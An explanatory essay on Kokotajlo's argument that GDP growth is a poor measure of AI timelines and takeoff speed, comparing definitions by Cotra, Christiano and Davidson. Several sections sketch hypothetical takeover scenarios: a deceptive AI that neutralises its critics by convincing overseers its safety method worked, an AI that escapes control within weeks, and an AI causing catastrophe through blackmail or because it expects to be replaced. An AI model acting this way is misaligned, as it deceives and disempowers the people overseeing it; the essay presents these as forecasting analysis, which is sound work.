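# Kokotajlo's case against using GDP to measure AI timelines and takeoff speeds

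## Which uses of GDP did the post oppose?

Daniel Kokotajlo posted the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on 29 December 2020 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk. AI forecasters disagree about timelines, meaning when AI will reach some decisive level of capability or impact, and about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI will go from modest to overwhelming capability or impact. By 2020 many forecasters stated their views on both in terms of economic growth, usually the growth of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. Kokotajlo thought this was a mistake, because people could lose the ability to prevent an AI catastrophe while the growth statistics still looked ordinary.

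Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced technology could cause suffering on a very large scale. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, as Rodriguez noted in a 2025 interview with him. He labelled the essay "Strong opinion, lightly held" and listed uses of GDP that he either disagreed with or thought needed cautionary notes. The list included some work he admired.

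### Why forecasters wanted an economic yardstick

Output figures are public, and scholars have at least rough estimates for all of recorded history and some time before it. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) used a series that begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, based on four million people with a subsistence income of $400 each. Figures that old are educated guesses, but a forecaster can use them to put a future AI boom on the same chart as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

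Older definitions of takeoff speed were much less useful to forecasters. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Measuring a duration requires a start and an end, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, observed that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred were "generally ambiguous".

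In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave another reason for defining AI by its economic effects. Her organisation wanted a name for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, without first having to settle whether such AI would be one program or many, or answer questions about whether it could love. Filan objected that this kind of definition leaves open what the program looks like or does. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback, and said that she and her colleagues had more specific pictures in mind when they discussed strategy.

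### Three definitions, and what they mean in annual growth

Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which circulated widely among AI forecasters, estimated when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. It defined TAI, in the wording Kokotajlo quoted, as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable to do so.

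Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Kokotajlo reported that the test had "received a lot of uptake".

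Some people also defined their timelines by the first year in which world output doubles. Kokotajlo liked this least of the three and called Cotra's definition much better.

These definitions are easier to compare as annual rates. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, and one that doubles in *T* years grows at 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. The table also includes the rate Kokotajlo suggested, in reply to a commenter, for growth noticeably faster than today's.

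| Benchmark | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly the present trend | 3% | 23 years |
| Kokotajlo's "noticeably higher" growth | 9% | 8 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | 30% | 2.6 years |
| One-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

The rates are approximate. Cotra told Filan that the doubling time would fall from 25 years to two and a half, which means annual growth would rise from 2.8% to 32%. A later Open Philanthropy report on explosive growth gave her threshold as about 20–30% a year. The bottom of that range is almost the same speed as Christiano's four-year doubling.

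The definitions differ in whether economic output must actually grow. Cotra's definition of TAI describes what a piece of software could do if people deployed it wherever it was profitable. To forecast its arrival, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a single model that would have the required effect if copied and used everywhere, and then asked when someone could afford that much computation. She did not infer the date from the growth trend. TAI in this sense could exist in a year when the world economy grew by 3%, because firms had not yet started using it. Christiano's test and the one-year doubling both concern recorded output, so an AI that sits unused, or that regulators keep off the market, contributes nothing to either. The difference between the two kinds of definition is the deployment lag, the time between a capability first existing and people using it widely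 enough to have a given effect. Kokotajlo's complaint about timing therefore applies with more force to Christiano's test and the one-year doubling than to Cotra's definition, which already excludes the lag in economic deployment.

### Growth as a barometer

Christiano's 2018 essay uses much faster growth as a simple way to describe the impact of incredibly powerful AI, and as a good barometer for its other consequences, including large military advantages. He argues that before anyone builds AI that can drive 100% growth, someone will build AI that can drive perhaps 50% growth, likely years earlier. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed, where "probably everyone is already freaking out". In a fast takeoff, by contrast, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year", a line that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over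 in 2021.

Using GDP as a barometer rests on the claim that worse versions of a technology are easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an impact. If that is right, economic growth and military power rise together, and anyone watching the growth figures gets years of notice about both. GDP is a reliable barometer only to the extent that this link holds. Most of Kokotajlo's essay challenges that link by describing ways AI could become politically or militarily decisive before it had much effect on output.

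Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is also easier to meet than it sounds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet the annual growth that AI adds over the five years is roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. People living through it would have perhaps two years between a strong boom and unprecedented growth.

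### Extrapolating the growth curve

Besides the definitions, Kokotajlo listed several inferences about AI that people draw from growth data. The most technical one relied on a model of economic history that David Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy.

Over the long run, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it has got bigger, whereas under exponential growth the percentage rate stays fixed. In the simplest equation with this property, output *Y* grows at a percentage rate proportional to *Y*^*B*, with *B* greater than zero. The solution is *Y* = *C* / (*t*\* − *t*)^(1/*B*), which goes to infinity at the finite date *t*\*. In Roodman's fitted curve, that date is 2047. Output is $500 trillion ten years before it and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, so each tenfold cut in the time remaining multiplies output about sixtyfold. Roodman then added random shocks, to allow for events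 like the Black Death, and still got a median explosion date of 2047, give or take 16 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), the version of the technical paper posted six years later, has the same median.

Kokotajlo had himself used Roodman's model to forecast transformative AI (TAI) in a November 2020 post, *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* He read the dates off Roodman's chart with a ruler. On the median path, output reaches ten times its 2019 level around 2040, and it doubles between 2037 and 2040. According to Cotra's report, if TAI arrives in year *Y*, the world economy would more than double by year *Y* + 4, so the median path puts TAI in about 2037. Reading the faster simulated paths the same way, he got about a 10% chance of TAI by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

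Before presenting these numbers, he said he did not believe them. The model used very little of the relevant information, he wrote, and the date it predicted for the explosion had been moving later for decades. He said anyone who insisted on using it should move the median well past 2037 and widen the spread. He thought it was useful only for rebutting people who said that TAI would be out of line with all of history. The conversion has another problem, which he did not mention, because it treats the year someone builds TAI as the year recorded output starts to double. With a five-year deployment lag, the same curve puts TAI in about 2032.

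Roodman was just as wary of the literal result, and took infinities in a model as a sign that it loses accuracy outside a certain range. Kokotajlo's GDP essay added a reason for caution based on cause and effect. If AI will be the cause of faster growth, then predicting AI from the growth curve is like extrapolating global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

### Reading AI off today's growth figures

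Other people drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. They told Kokotajlo that growth has stagnated for a century or so, so the long acceleration is over and TAI is very unlikely. Growth has indeed slowed. Roodman found that output since 1990 had grown more slowly and steadily than the model predicted from earlier history, but he also pointed out that previous slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation. Kokotajlo's point about cause and effect applies here too, because a slow half-century before a technology exists is weak evidence about whether anyone will invent it. I think it is still some evidence, since useful ideas may be getting harder to find, as the rising cost of improving computer chips suggests, and that would slow AI research too.

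Two more of the inferences the post opposed reason backwards from a future boom in growth. The first is that anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance of TAI by 2032 must also think there is close to a 50% chance of 8% growth by 2025, since TAI will push growth far above 8% and progress is usually continuous. The second is that TAI must be at least five years away, because if AI were about to raise growth enormously, it would already be raising it a little.

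Continuity alone doesn't support either argument, because it implies that growth passes through 8% on its way to 30% but doesn't determine how long that takes. In the tripling example above, which counts as a slow takeoff on Christiano's own test, AI's contribution to growth goes from 7% to 50% in two years. Somebody who expected that path, with growth reaching 30% in 2032, would expect 8% growth in about 2030 and nothing unusual in 2025. The inference is even weaker on Cotra's definition, because TAI could exist in 2032 before it had any effect on recorded output. Both arguments also require weaker AI systems to be profitable and widely deployed many years before transformative ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about adoption that needs separate evidence.

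### The point of no return

Kokotajlo had already proposed that timelines track the point of no return, the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, his post from October 2020, started from conversations about careers. People who expect AI soon tend to avoid plans that take decades to produce results, since by then it may be too late. Kokotajlo took "too late" to mean after the point of no return, which could come years before the more obvious deadline, the day an AI takes political control of the world.

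Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could become too late to prevent an AI disaster before the disaster happens. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. The AI's conquest might take years, but its outcome is settled before it starts. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and it has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same basic idea about existential risks in general, that people should focus more on "the time when you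 can do something about it" than on the date of the disaster.

The point of no return is less convenient to measure than GDP, because no agency publishes it and people could pass it without noticing. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and even that this might have already begun. But the point of no return is more relevant to someone deciding what to work on, who needs to know how long their work can still make a difference. Forecasters can also use much of the existing methodology to predict it. A reviewer commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's announcement of her report, called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and recommended using its framework to forecast the point of no return instead of TAI.

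The GDP essay applies this concept to timelines and takeoff speed, both of which forecasters had been measuring by economic growth. Kokotajlo argued that growth is a poor guide to how much time is left, because an AI-caused point of no return is reasonably likely to come before world growth noticeably speeds up, and could also come years after. Kokotajlo also argued that growth is a poor measure of takeoff speed, because a four-year doubling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the things that make a slow takeoff safer, such as early warnings and wide awareness of the risk.

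## Why might the point of no return come before growth accelerates?

Kokotajlo first argues that AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. Kokotajlo thought other developments, such as space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, were unlikely to speed up the world economy in the next twenty years. Robots might, but only because of advances in AI vision, motor control and the ability to follow instructions. So growth will speed up some time after AI gains one set of abilities, and people will lose the power to reduce AI risk some time after it gains another set. The two sets may overlap a lot or very little.

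### Capability plus lag

Suppose that in year *G* someone first builds AI that could accelerate growth, and that its use shows up in world output *g* years later. Suppose also that in year *P* someone first builds AI that could cause a point of no return, and that it does so *p* years later. The point of no return comes before growth accelerates whenever *P* + *p* < *G* + *g*, or equivalently *P* − *G* < *g* − *p*. In other words, any head start for the growth-producing AI is shorter than the extra time it takes to have its effect.

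In a made-up example, engineers build AI in 2030 that could automate much of the economy, but firms need six years to adopt it, so growth accelerates in 2036. In 2033 a developer builds a more capable AI that could escape human control, and within a year it has made itself impossible to stop. The point of no return comes in 2034, two years before growth accelerates, even though the AI that causes it was built three years after the AI that causes the growth. If firms needed only two years, growth would accelerate in 2032 and the order would reverse. Christiano later replied to Kokotajlo that AI products will have short development cycles, which amounts to saying that the delay between building the AI and faster growth will be short.

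Kokotajlo put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to come together. They have to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the lags are similar. Most of the first half of his essay lists eight ways the point of no return could come first, plus a ninth entry for "unknown unknowns". Some make *P* or *p* small, and others make *g* large.

### Ways to lose control early

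The skills that win political or military contests may be easier to build into an AI than those needed to run a whole economy. Researchers have often been wrong about which skills would come first. Conquest can also be quick. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, starting with a small force and a modest technological advantage, and Kokotajlo suspected that politics moves faster than war. Transforming the economy, by contrast, means designing and testing many products, building factories and chip plants, and competing with established firms that have already paid their fixed costs.

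New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. An AI that costs a million dollars a day might be a bargain for a political faction that uses it as a secret strategist, but it is too expensive to replace ordinary workers. A worker paid $100,000 a year costs about $274 a day, so an AI doing one such job would have to become roughly 3,650 times cheaper to compete. If the price fell tenfold every year, that would take about three and a half years.

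Kokotajlo thought that an AI with bad goals could win by neutralising the people who might stop it, without conquering anything, because it would then have as much time as it needed. In 2020 he described those people as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". If a developer's safety method failed and produced such an AI, the AI would have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked and that its critics were paranoid, which many respected humans would be saying anyway. Kokotajlo did not expect rivalry between several such AIs to save us, since European empires fought each other while conquering other peoples. This is one of his better scenarios, but it depends on the opposition staying small, and *p* gets longer if governments start to take the risk seriously.

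AI with no goals of its own could have a similar effect. A company or government project that dismisses AI risk might use its latest systems to win the argument about safety. Persuasion tools might also damage public reasoning, as in the example from his October 2020 post.

Kokotajlo suggested that destroying civilisation may be easier than making it grow faster. He wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe but none could accelerate world growth, though he didn't name them. AI might give more people the means to cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. An AI might also cause one itself, as part of a blackmail attempt, because it expects other systems to replace it, or because it has a way to survive and rebuild.

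### Ways for growth to lag

In two of the scenarios, useful technology exists but isn't yet raising output. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research off the market. Or AI might speed up research so much that products can't keep pace. By the time one generation of tools had pushed growth above 3%, engineers would have built several better ones, including one that is dangerous and acts quickly.

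Kokotajlo later added the possibility that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the regulators. He credited this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky said that GDP could already be twice as high "if it was legal to build houses and hire people". Early AI might make a quadrupling possible, he argued, but it wouldn't change the law. Developers would go after easy profits in lightly regulated businesses, which do little for mining or steel production. In his debate with Christiano, he said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time". He and Christiano recorded that he expected world GDP to stay on trend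 until the world ended abruptly.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, a researcher whose thinking influenced Open Philanthropy's views on AI, disagreed and went through the US economy sector by sector. Manufacturing is worth trillions of dollars, he said, and robotic factories are legal. Restaurants, grocery stores and hotels come to about a trillion, and software, whose development is almost unregulated, to nearly half a trillion. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on an AI's advice. Yudkowsky objected that Shulman's forecast left out the usual disasters and failures to use what is already available. Shulman answered that past growth figures include a normal amount of failure, and that AI would still have a very large effect after a similar allowance for failure.

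I think Shulman's argument in this exchange was stronger for the economy as a whole, because regulation can delay AI in housing or medicine for years without stopping it in warehouses, sales and software. But Shulman also expected human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion, or the end of the world, in less than a year. Any economic warning would therefore have to come from weaker systems, and firms would have to have put them to use in time.

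Economic history gives some reason to expect a long delay before AI accelerates growth. Commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, quoted *The Economics of Growth*, a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They write that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer require costly restructuring, so they may at first reduce output, productivity and employment. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point.

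In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson tried to explain why productivity growth had halved over a decade in which AI was improving quickly. They considered false hopes, mismeasurement and gains that went to only a few people, but thought slow implementation was probably the biggest cause. Firms have to retrain staff and reorganise work before a new technology pays off. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as an output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. More recently, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas suggested that the economy may be on the falling part of such a curve with AI, although better tools and reorganised firms should reveal the gains before long.

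This literature supports a large *g*, but it is mostly about technologies that people had to install and learn to use without AI's help. Shulman expected later AI to help manage its own introduction, which would shorten the wait. There is no comparable research on *p*. Kokotajlo's main evidence that *p* could be short is that some conquests were fast.

### The fork argument

Kokotajlo also sketched a more general argument that GDP is a bad guide whether AI gains the strategically important skills together or separately. If the skills are closely related, AI gets them all at about the same time and quickly goes from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well and cheaply. This is the classic fast takeoff, in which growth speeds up shortly after the point of no return. If the skills come separately, the ones that accelerate the economy could arrive before or after the ones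 that cause a point of no return.

If AI's skills arrive together, the argument depends on how long the transition takes. Kokotajlo describes a stage in which AI can do everything, but "badly and expensively". If that stage lasted several years, firms could find profitable uses for mediocre AI, and growth would pick up before anyone lost control. Even if the skills arrive separately, they could arrive in a predictable order. If AI reliably learned to do office work and drive trucks years before it learned to outmanoeuvre governments, rising growth would be a useful early warning. Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt that order, but separate arrival alone doesn't rule it out.

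### Does the point of no return probably come first?

The essay described an early point of no return as "reasonably likely" and warned readers not to be confident about it. In a review of the essay about a year later, Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return "will probably come before" growth accelerates, which is a stronger claim and needs more support.

Uncertainty about *G*, *g*, *P* and *p* is enough to make GDP a noisy signal. Suppose the gap between the point of no return and the acceleration of growth is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of four years. The chance that they happen within a year of each other is then only 20%, so anyone who uses one to date the other will usually be wrong by more than a year. But the chance that the point of no return comes first is still 50%. To argue that it probably comes first, Kokotajlo needs a reason to expect growth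 to accelerate later on average. If the average delay is two years and the spread is the same, the chance rises to 69%.

Kokotajlo listed scenarios in which the point of no return could come before growth accelerates. He said that having more than one makes it likelier that at least one will happen in time. This is true, but how much likelier depends on how much the scenarios overlap. Eight independent scenarios with a 10% chance each give a 57% chance that at least one happens. If all eight would happen in exactly the same circumstances, that chance is still 10%. Several of Kokotajlo's scenarios overlap because they involve AI, or people using it, winning an argument about safety.

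The point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. Narrow AI might automate offices and warehouses for a decade before any system is good at strategy. Early accidents might lead governments to guard against a takeover while the economy booms. Safety methods might work well on the systems that cause the boom but fail on much later ones. Kokotajlo accepted that the order could be reversed in this way, but he didn't try to estimate how likely such cases are compared with his own.

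One reason the point of no return might come first is that a single narrow AI ability could be enough to cause it, while reaching Kokotajlo's threshold of 9% world growth requires AI to be useful across much of the economy. Software, for example, made up about 2% of US output in 2021, or half a trillion dollars. If software output doubled in a year and everything else grew normally, US growth would rise by only about two percentage points.

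Cotra's definition of transformative AI leaves out the deployment lag, so *g* disappears and the question becomes whether *P* + *p* comes before *G*. In the made-up example, transformative AI arrives in 2030, four years before the point of no return, so its arrival gives plenty of warning, while recorded growth gives none. But *G* and *P* can still differ, so in other cases the point of no return could come before transformative AI.

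| Reason the point of no return might come first | Does it still apply under Cotra's definition? |
|---|---|
| Political or military skills are easier to build | Yes |
| AI is affordable for one decisive use but not for mass labour | Yes, because wide use isn't yet profitable |
| AI quickly neutralises its opposition | Only if it can do this before it could transform the economy |
| Persuasion tools damage public reasoning | Yes |
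| Catastrophe is easier to cause than growth | Yes |
| Governments hoard the technology | No |
| Research tools improve faster than products ship | No |
| Regulation blocks economic use | No |

### Europe before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonial expansion. By 1700, he wrote, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. But on Roodman's chart, world output in 1700 still seems to follow the trend it had been on since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth really picked up around 1850. In the year 1000 nobody could have said whether Western or Eastern powers would come to dominate the world, but Kokotajlo thought it was pretty clear by 1700, when others could do little to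 change the outcome.

Kokotajlo used this history against Christiano, who had described a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If that comparison holds, something like the colonial conquests should happen before growth visibly speeds up. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. He wasn't sure what the historical equivalent of an AI alignment failure would be, and he noted that computers and the internet might correspond to ships, and AI to the steam engine. The judgement about 1700 is also easier to make in hindsight, because no European power ruled China or most of India at the time.

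A critic replied that growth had already accelerated by 1700. The critic was probably Christiano, since Kokotajlo later wrote that Christiano had objected to his historical precedent. The critic compared population estimates from the Maddison Project, which compiles long-run economic data, with older and less certain figures for the world. Population is a rough stand-in for output in this period because most extra production went to feeding more people.

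| Annual population growth | UK | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Kokotajlo answered that 0.14% annual growth was not unusual. His estimates of world output showed faster growth in several earlier centuries, and he thought 1700 was the first time an observer could have recognised a new pattern. The critic replied that 0.14% is very fast if it lasts. It doubles the total in about 500 years (1.0014^500 ≈ 2). From 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have multiplied the total by about 4,000, while standard estimates imply a factor closer to 50. Populations recovering from plague or war can grow much faster for a century, but a 500-year average includes the disasters as well as the recoveries.

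The critic then shrank the timescale to show how the same history would look in a modern economy. US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. Kokotajlo's observer doesn't admit that growth has changed until the end of those seven years. The critic didn't explain the conversion, but the numbers fit the UK figures. The UK population roughly doubled in the 500 years from 1000 to 1500 and slightly more than doubled in the 200 years from 1500 to 1700. Dividing those periods by about 30 gives roughly 15 and seven years.

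A doubling in seven years means growth of about 10% a year, which is above Kokotajlo's 9% threshold. So if we go by the leading country's growth, the warning comes before the equivalent of 1700, though probably not before the equivalent of 1519, when Cortés reached Mexico. World figures support Kokotajlo better. Multiplying the world rates in the table by 30 gives 2.7% a year before 1500, 5.4% from 1500 to 1700, and 12% only after 1700.

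Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would speed up there first. But he still thought the point of no return could come well before growth accelerated. He also suggested that economists might dismiss most of a seven-year doubling as noise and recovery from an earlier crisis. He conceded that the industrial revolution supported this view of the point of no return less than he had believed.

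## If not by GDP, how should takeoff speed be judged?

Forecasters care about takeoff speed largely because they expect a slow takeoff to leave more chances to notice mistakes and correct them. Kokotajlo proposed asking directly whether those chances would exist. He defined the crucial period as the time leading up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause, and listed five conditions that might hold during it:

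- Warning shots: people see smaller AI failures, and can learn from them, before a catastrophic one.
- Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from each other, instead of all being fine-tuned copies of one model.
- Risk awareness: "everyone is freaking out about AI", and many more people worry about its risks.
- Multipolarity: many projects contribute to AI progress, not just a few.
- Craziness: the world is already strange, important things are happening fast, and new technologies have upset people's strategic expectations.

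By this definition, a takeoff is slow to the extent that the five conditions hold. Some might hold without the others, and Kokotajlo thought it useful that the definition makes people ask which ones would hold.

Kokotajlo said little about why each condition belongs on the list. Heterogeneity matters because a flaw in a shared model would be present in every copy. Multipolarity and craziness could help or hurt. With many AI projects, no single developer's mistake determines the outcome, but an agreement to slow down needs more parties. None of the conditions is a length of time, though craziness requires important things to happen fast.

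### Relevance against precision

Kokotajlo admitted that his definition lacked precise criteria, while world output is concrete and easy to measure. But he argued that it is better to start with what matters and work hard to make it precise than to settle for something precise that doesn't matter. He also thought that better proxies than world output already existed.

The main objection to the five conditions is that nobody can bet on them or score a forecast about them. Suppose several AI accidents alarm the public, but two companies own all the leading systems and both build on similar models. Two forecasters could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow, because the conditions have no weights. They might not know when the crucial period ended, since people could pass the point of no return without noticing. Under Christiano's test, they would only have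 to look up whether output doubled over four years before it doubled in one year.

Researchers can also apply a growth test to the past, as Kokotajlo had done earlier in 2020. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), an AI Impacts survey for which he was the corresponding author, looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, neither of which was the industrial revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably hadn't doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. At the pace of the preceding 15,000 years, a doubling would have taken about 45,000. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore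 have precedents, but weak ones, because the estimates for those millennia are rough and far apart.

Kokotajlo's defence is stronger if we read the five conditions as a standard for choosing proxies. They describe what a good proxy should track, but forecasters still need a proxy.

### Two cases where the definitions disagree

Kokotajlo thought that his conditions and Christiano's test were probably correlated, though not very strongly. He described two scenarios in which they diverge.

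In the first scenario, new technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weak AI is already very profitable, many projects are competing, and there have been plenty of warning shots. Then someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The AGI is deceptive and neutralises its opposition before the earlier inventions have changed the growth figures. Research then speeds up so much that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without passing through 30%. At 3% a year, output grows by about 13% in four years, and at 300% it quadruples in one. Since no four-year doubling comes first, this is a fast takeoff on Christiano's test.

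AI could be very profitable while growth stayed close to 3%. World output is about $100 trillion a year, so AI that added a trillion dollars over three years would raise annual growth by only about a third of a percentage point.

In the second scenario, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to scale up existing designs. The resulting AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralises its opposition. Running one copy continuously at human speed for a year would cost about $88 million, which a government could easily afford. But the hourly cost is 200 times that of a professional who earns $50 an hour, so the AGI can't yet transform the economy. Costs, shortages of computing power and leftover safety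 restrictions slow growth enough that output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

| | Slow deployment | Expensive AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the point of no return | Many projects, many warning shots, wide alarm | One government-backed project |
| Growth after the point of no return | Jumps from 3% to 300% | Four-year doubling, then one-year doubling |
| Verdict on Christiano's test | Fast | Slow |
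| Verdict on Kokotajlo's conditions | Slow | Fast |

The verdicts differ because Kokotajlo's conditions describe the world before the point of no return, while in both scenarios the growth that determines the result of Christiano's test comes afterwards. Kokotajlo said there would be cases where the verdicts differ even if we set aside an early point of no return, but both of his examples depend on one, which weakens his argument. Anyone who expects growth to accelerate before that point, as Christiano does, can reject both examples.

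A hypothetical case can avoid this problem. Suppose narrow AI automates factories and offices, and world output doubles in four years. One laboratory then secretly builds a much more general system and loses control of it within weeks. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but people had no warning shots from the more general kind of AI, and a single project controlled it. The boom would probably have made people more worried about AI, though, so some of Kokotajlo's conditions would hold and the two definitions would disagree only in part.

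### Amendments from readers

A commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability to Kokotajlo's conditions. This condition fails if someone builds an AI with some transformative ability when most actors, weighted by influence, think it very unlikely that anyone will do so within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered a broader category for how surprised the relevant actors are when AGI or alignment failures arrive. Foreseeability is easier to check than most of his conditions because researchers could survey those actors in advance.

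Another reader proposed adding cooperation between the people and organisations involved to the list, since those who cooperate might agree to be more careful. Kokotajlo replied that comments like this were convincing him his list wasn't exhaustive, and that figuring out how all these variables interact would take a lot of work.

The same reader asked whether shares in companies like Google might rise before output did. Kokotajlo thought AI companies' share prices were a significantly better metric than world GDP, but still not a great one. Investors pay for expected profits, so prices can move years before firms use a technology. But a secret government project has no share price, and an AI that is mainly useful for winning political contests may earn its owner very little.

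### From output to capabilities

In one version of the essay, Kokotajlo argued that AI might have to automate, say, 30% of the tasks people do before it accelerates growth, and that by then it might also be able to do enough of those tasks to cause a point of no return. He was answering the objection that some faster growth should come first, because there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return.

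Tom Davidson used the same unit, the share of tasks AI can do, to measure takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He considered counting the years it takes economic growth to rise from 5% to 30%, but decided against it because bottlenecks could make the effect of explosive AI progress on GDP small or very late. Instead he counted the years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

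Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. One success, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He estimated that training AI able to do everything would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI able to do 20%. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, those four orders of magnitude take eight years. Allowing for AI's help with research cut this to five years, and allowing for uncertainty about the inputs gave a median of about three.

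Davidson's measure gives the same result as Kokotajlo's judgment in the slow-deployment scenario, because several years pass between useful AI and AGI even though output hasn't changed. It doesn't help with the expensive AGI, which isn't profitable enough to count as readily automating most tasks and so could cause a point of no return before the period Davidson measures begins. Davidson also acknowledged that his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, the abilities that matter most in several of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

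According to the 2023 LessWrong post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, some people refused to count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they, like Yudkowsky, expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy. The post argued that forecasters still need a name for a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everyone rich, since the same rules might not stop researchers from using those tools for AI safety. That would be a benefit of a slow takeoff that isn't among Kokotajlo's five conditions. A commenter recommended looking for a measure that, unlike GDP, would have shown computers replacing typists.

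People also objected to the word "slow". In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander noted that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense always faster than a "fast" one, because AI is more capable at every point. It can also finish sooner, since AI that is useful early can speed up later research. In 2024 the LessWrong user Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that people kept taking the term to mean that AI was far off. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". These words avoid that confusion but leave out duration, because steady progress could still go from useful AI to superhuman AI in a year.

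### When GDP misses the change altogether

Kokotajlo objects that GDP growth may accelerate too late to be a useful warning. John Wentworth and Philip Trammell made a different objection, that GDP might not reflect a transformation even after it has happened.

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth argued that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology hasn't revolutionised, because a product counts for less in the total when it becomes extremely cheap. Growth could therefore look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, as long as some things people want stayed scarce.

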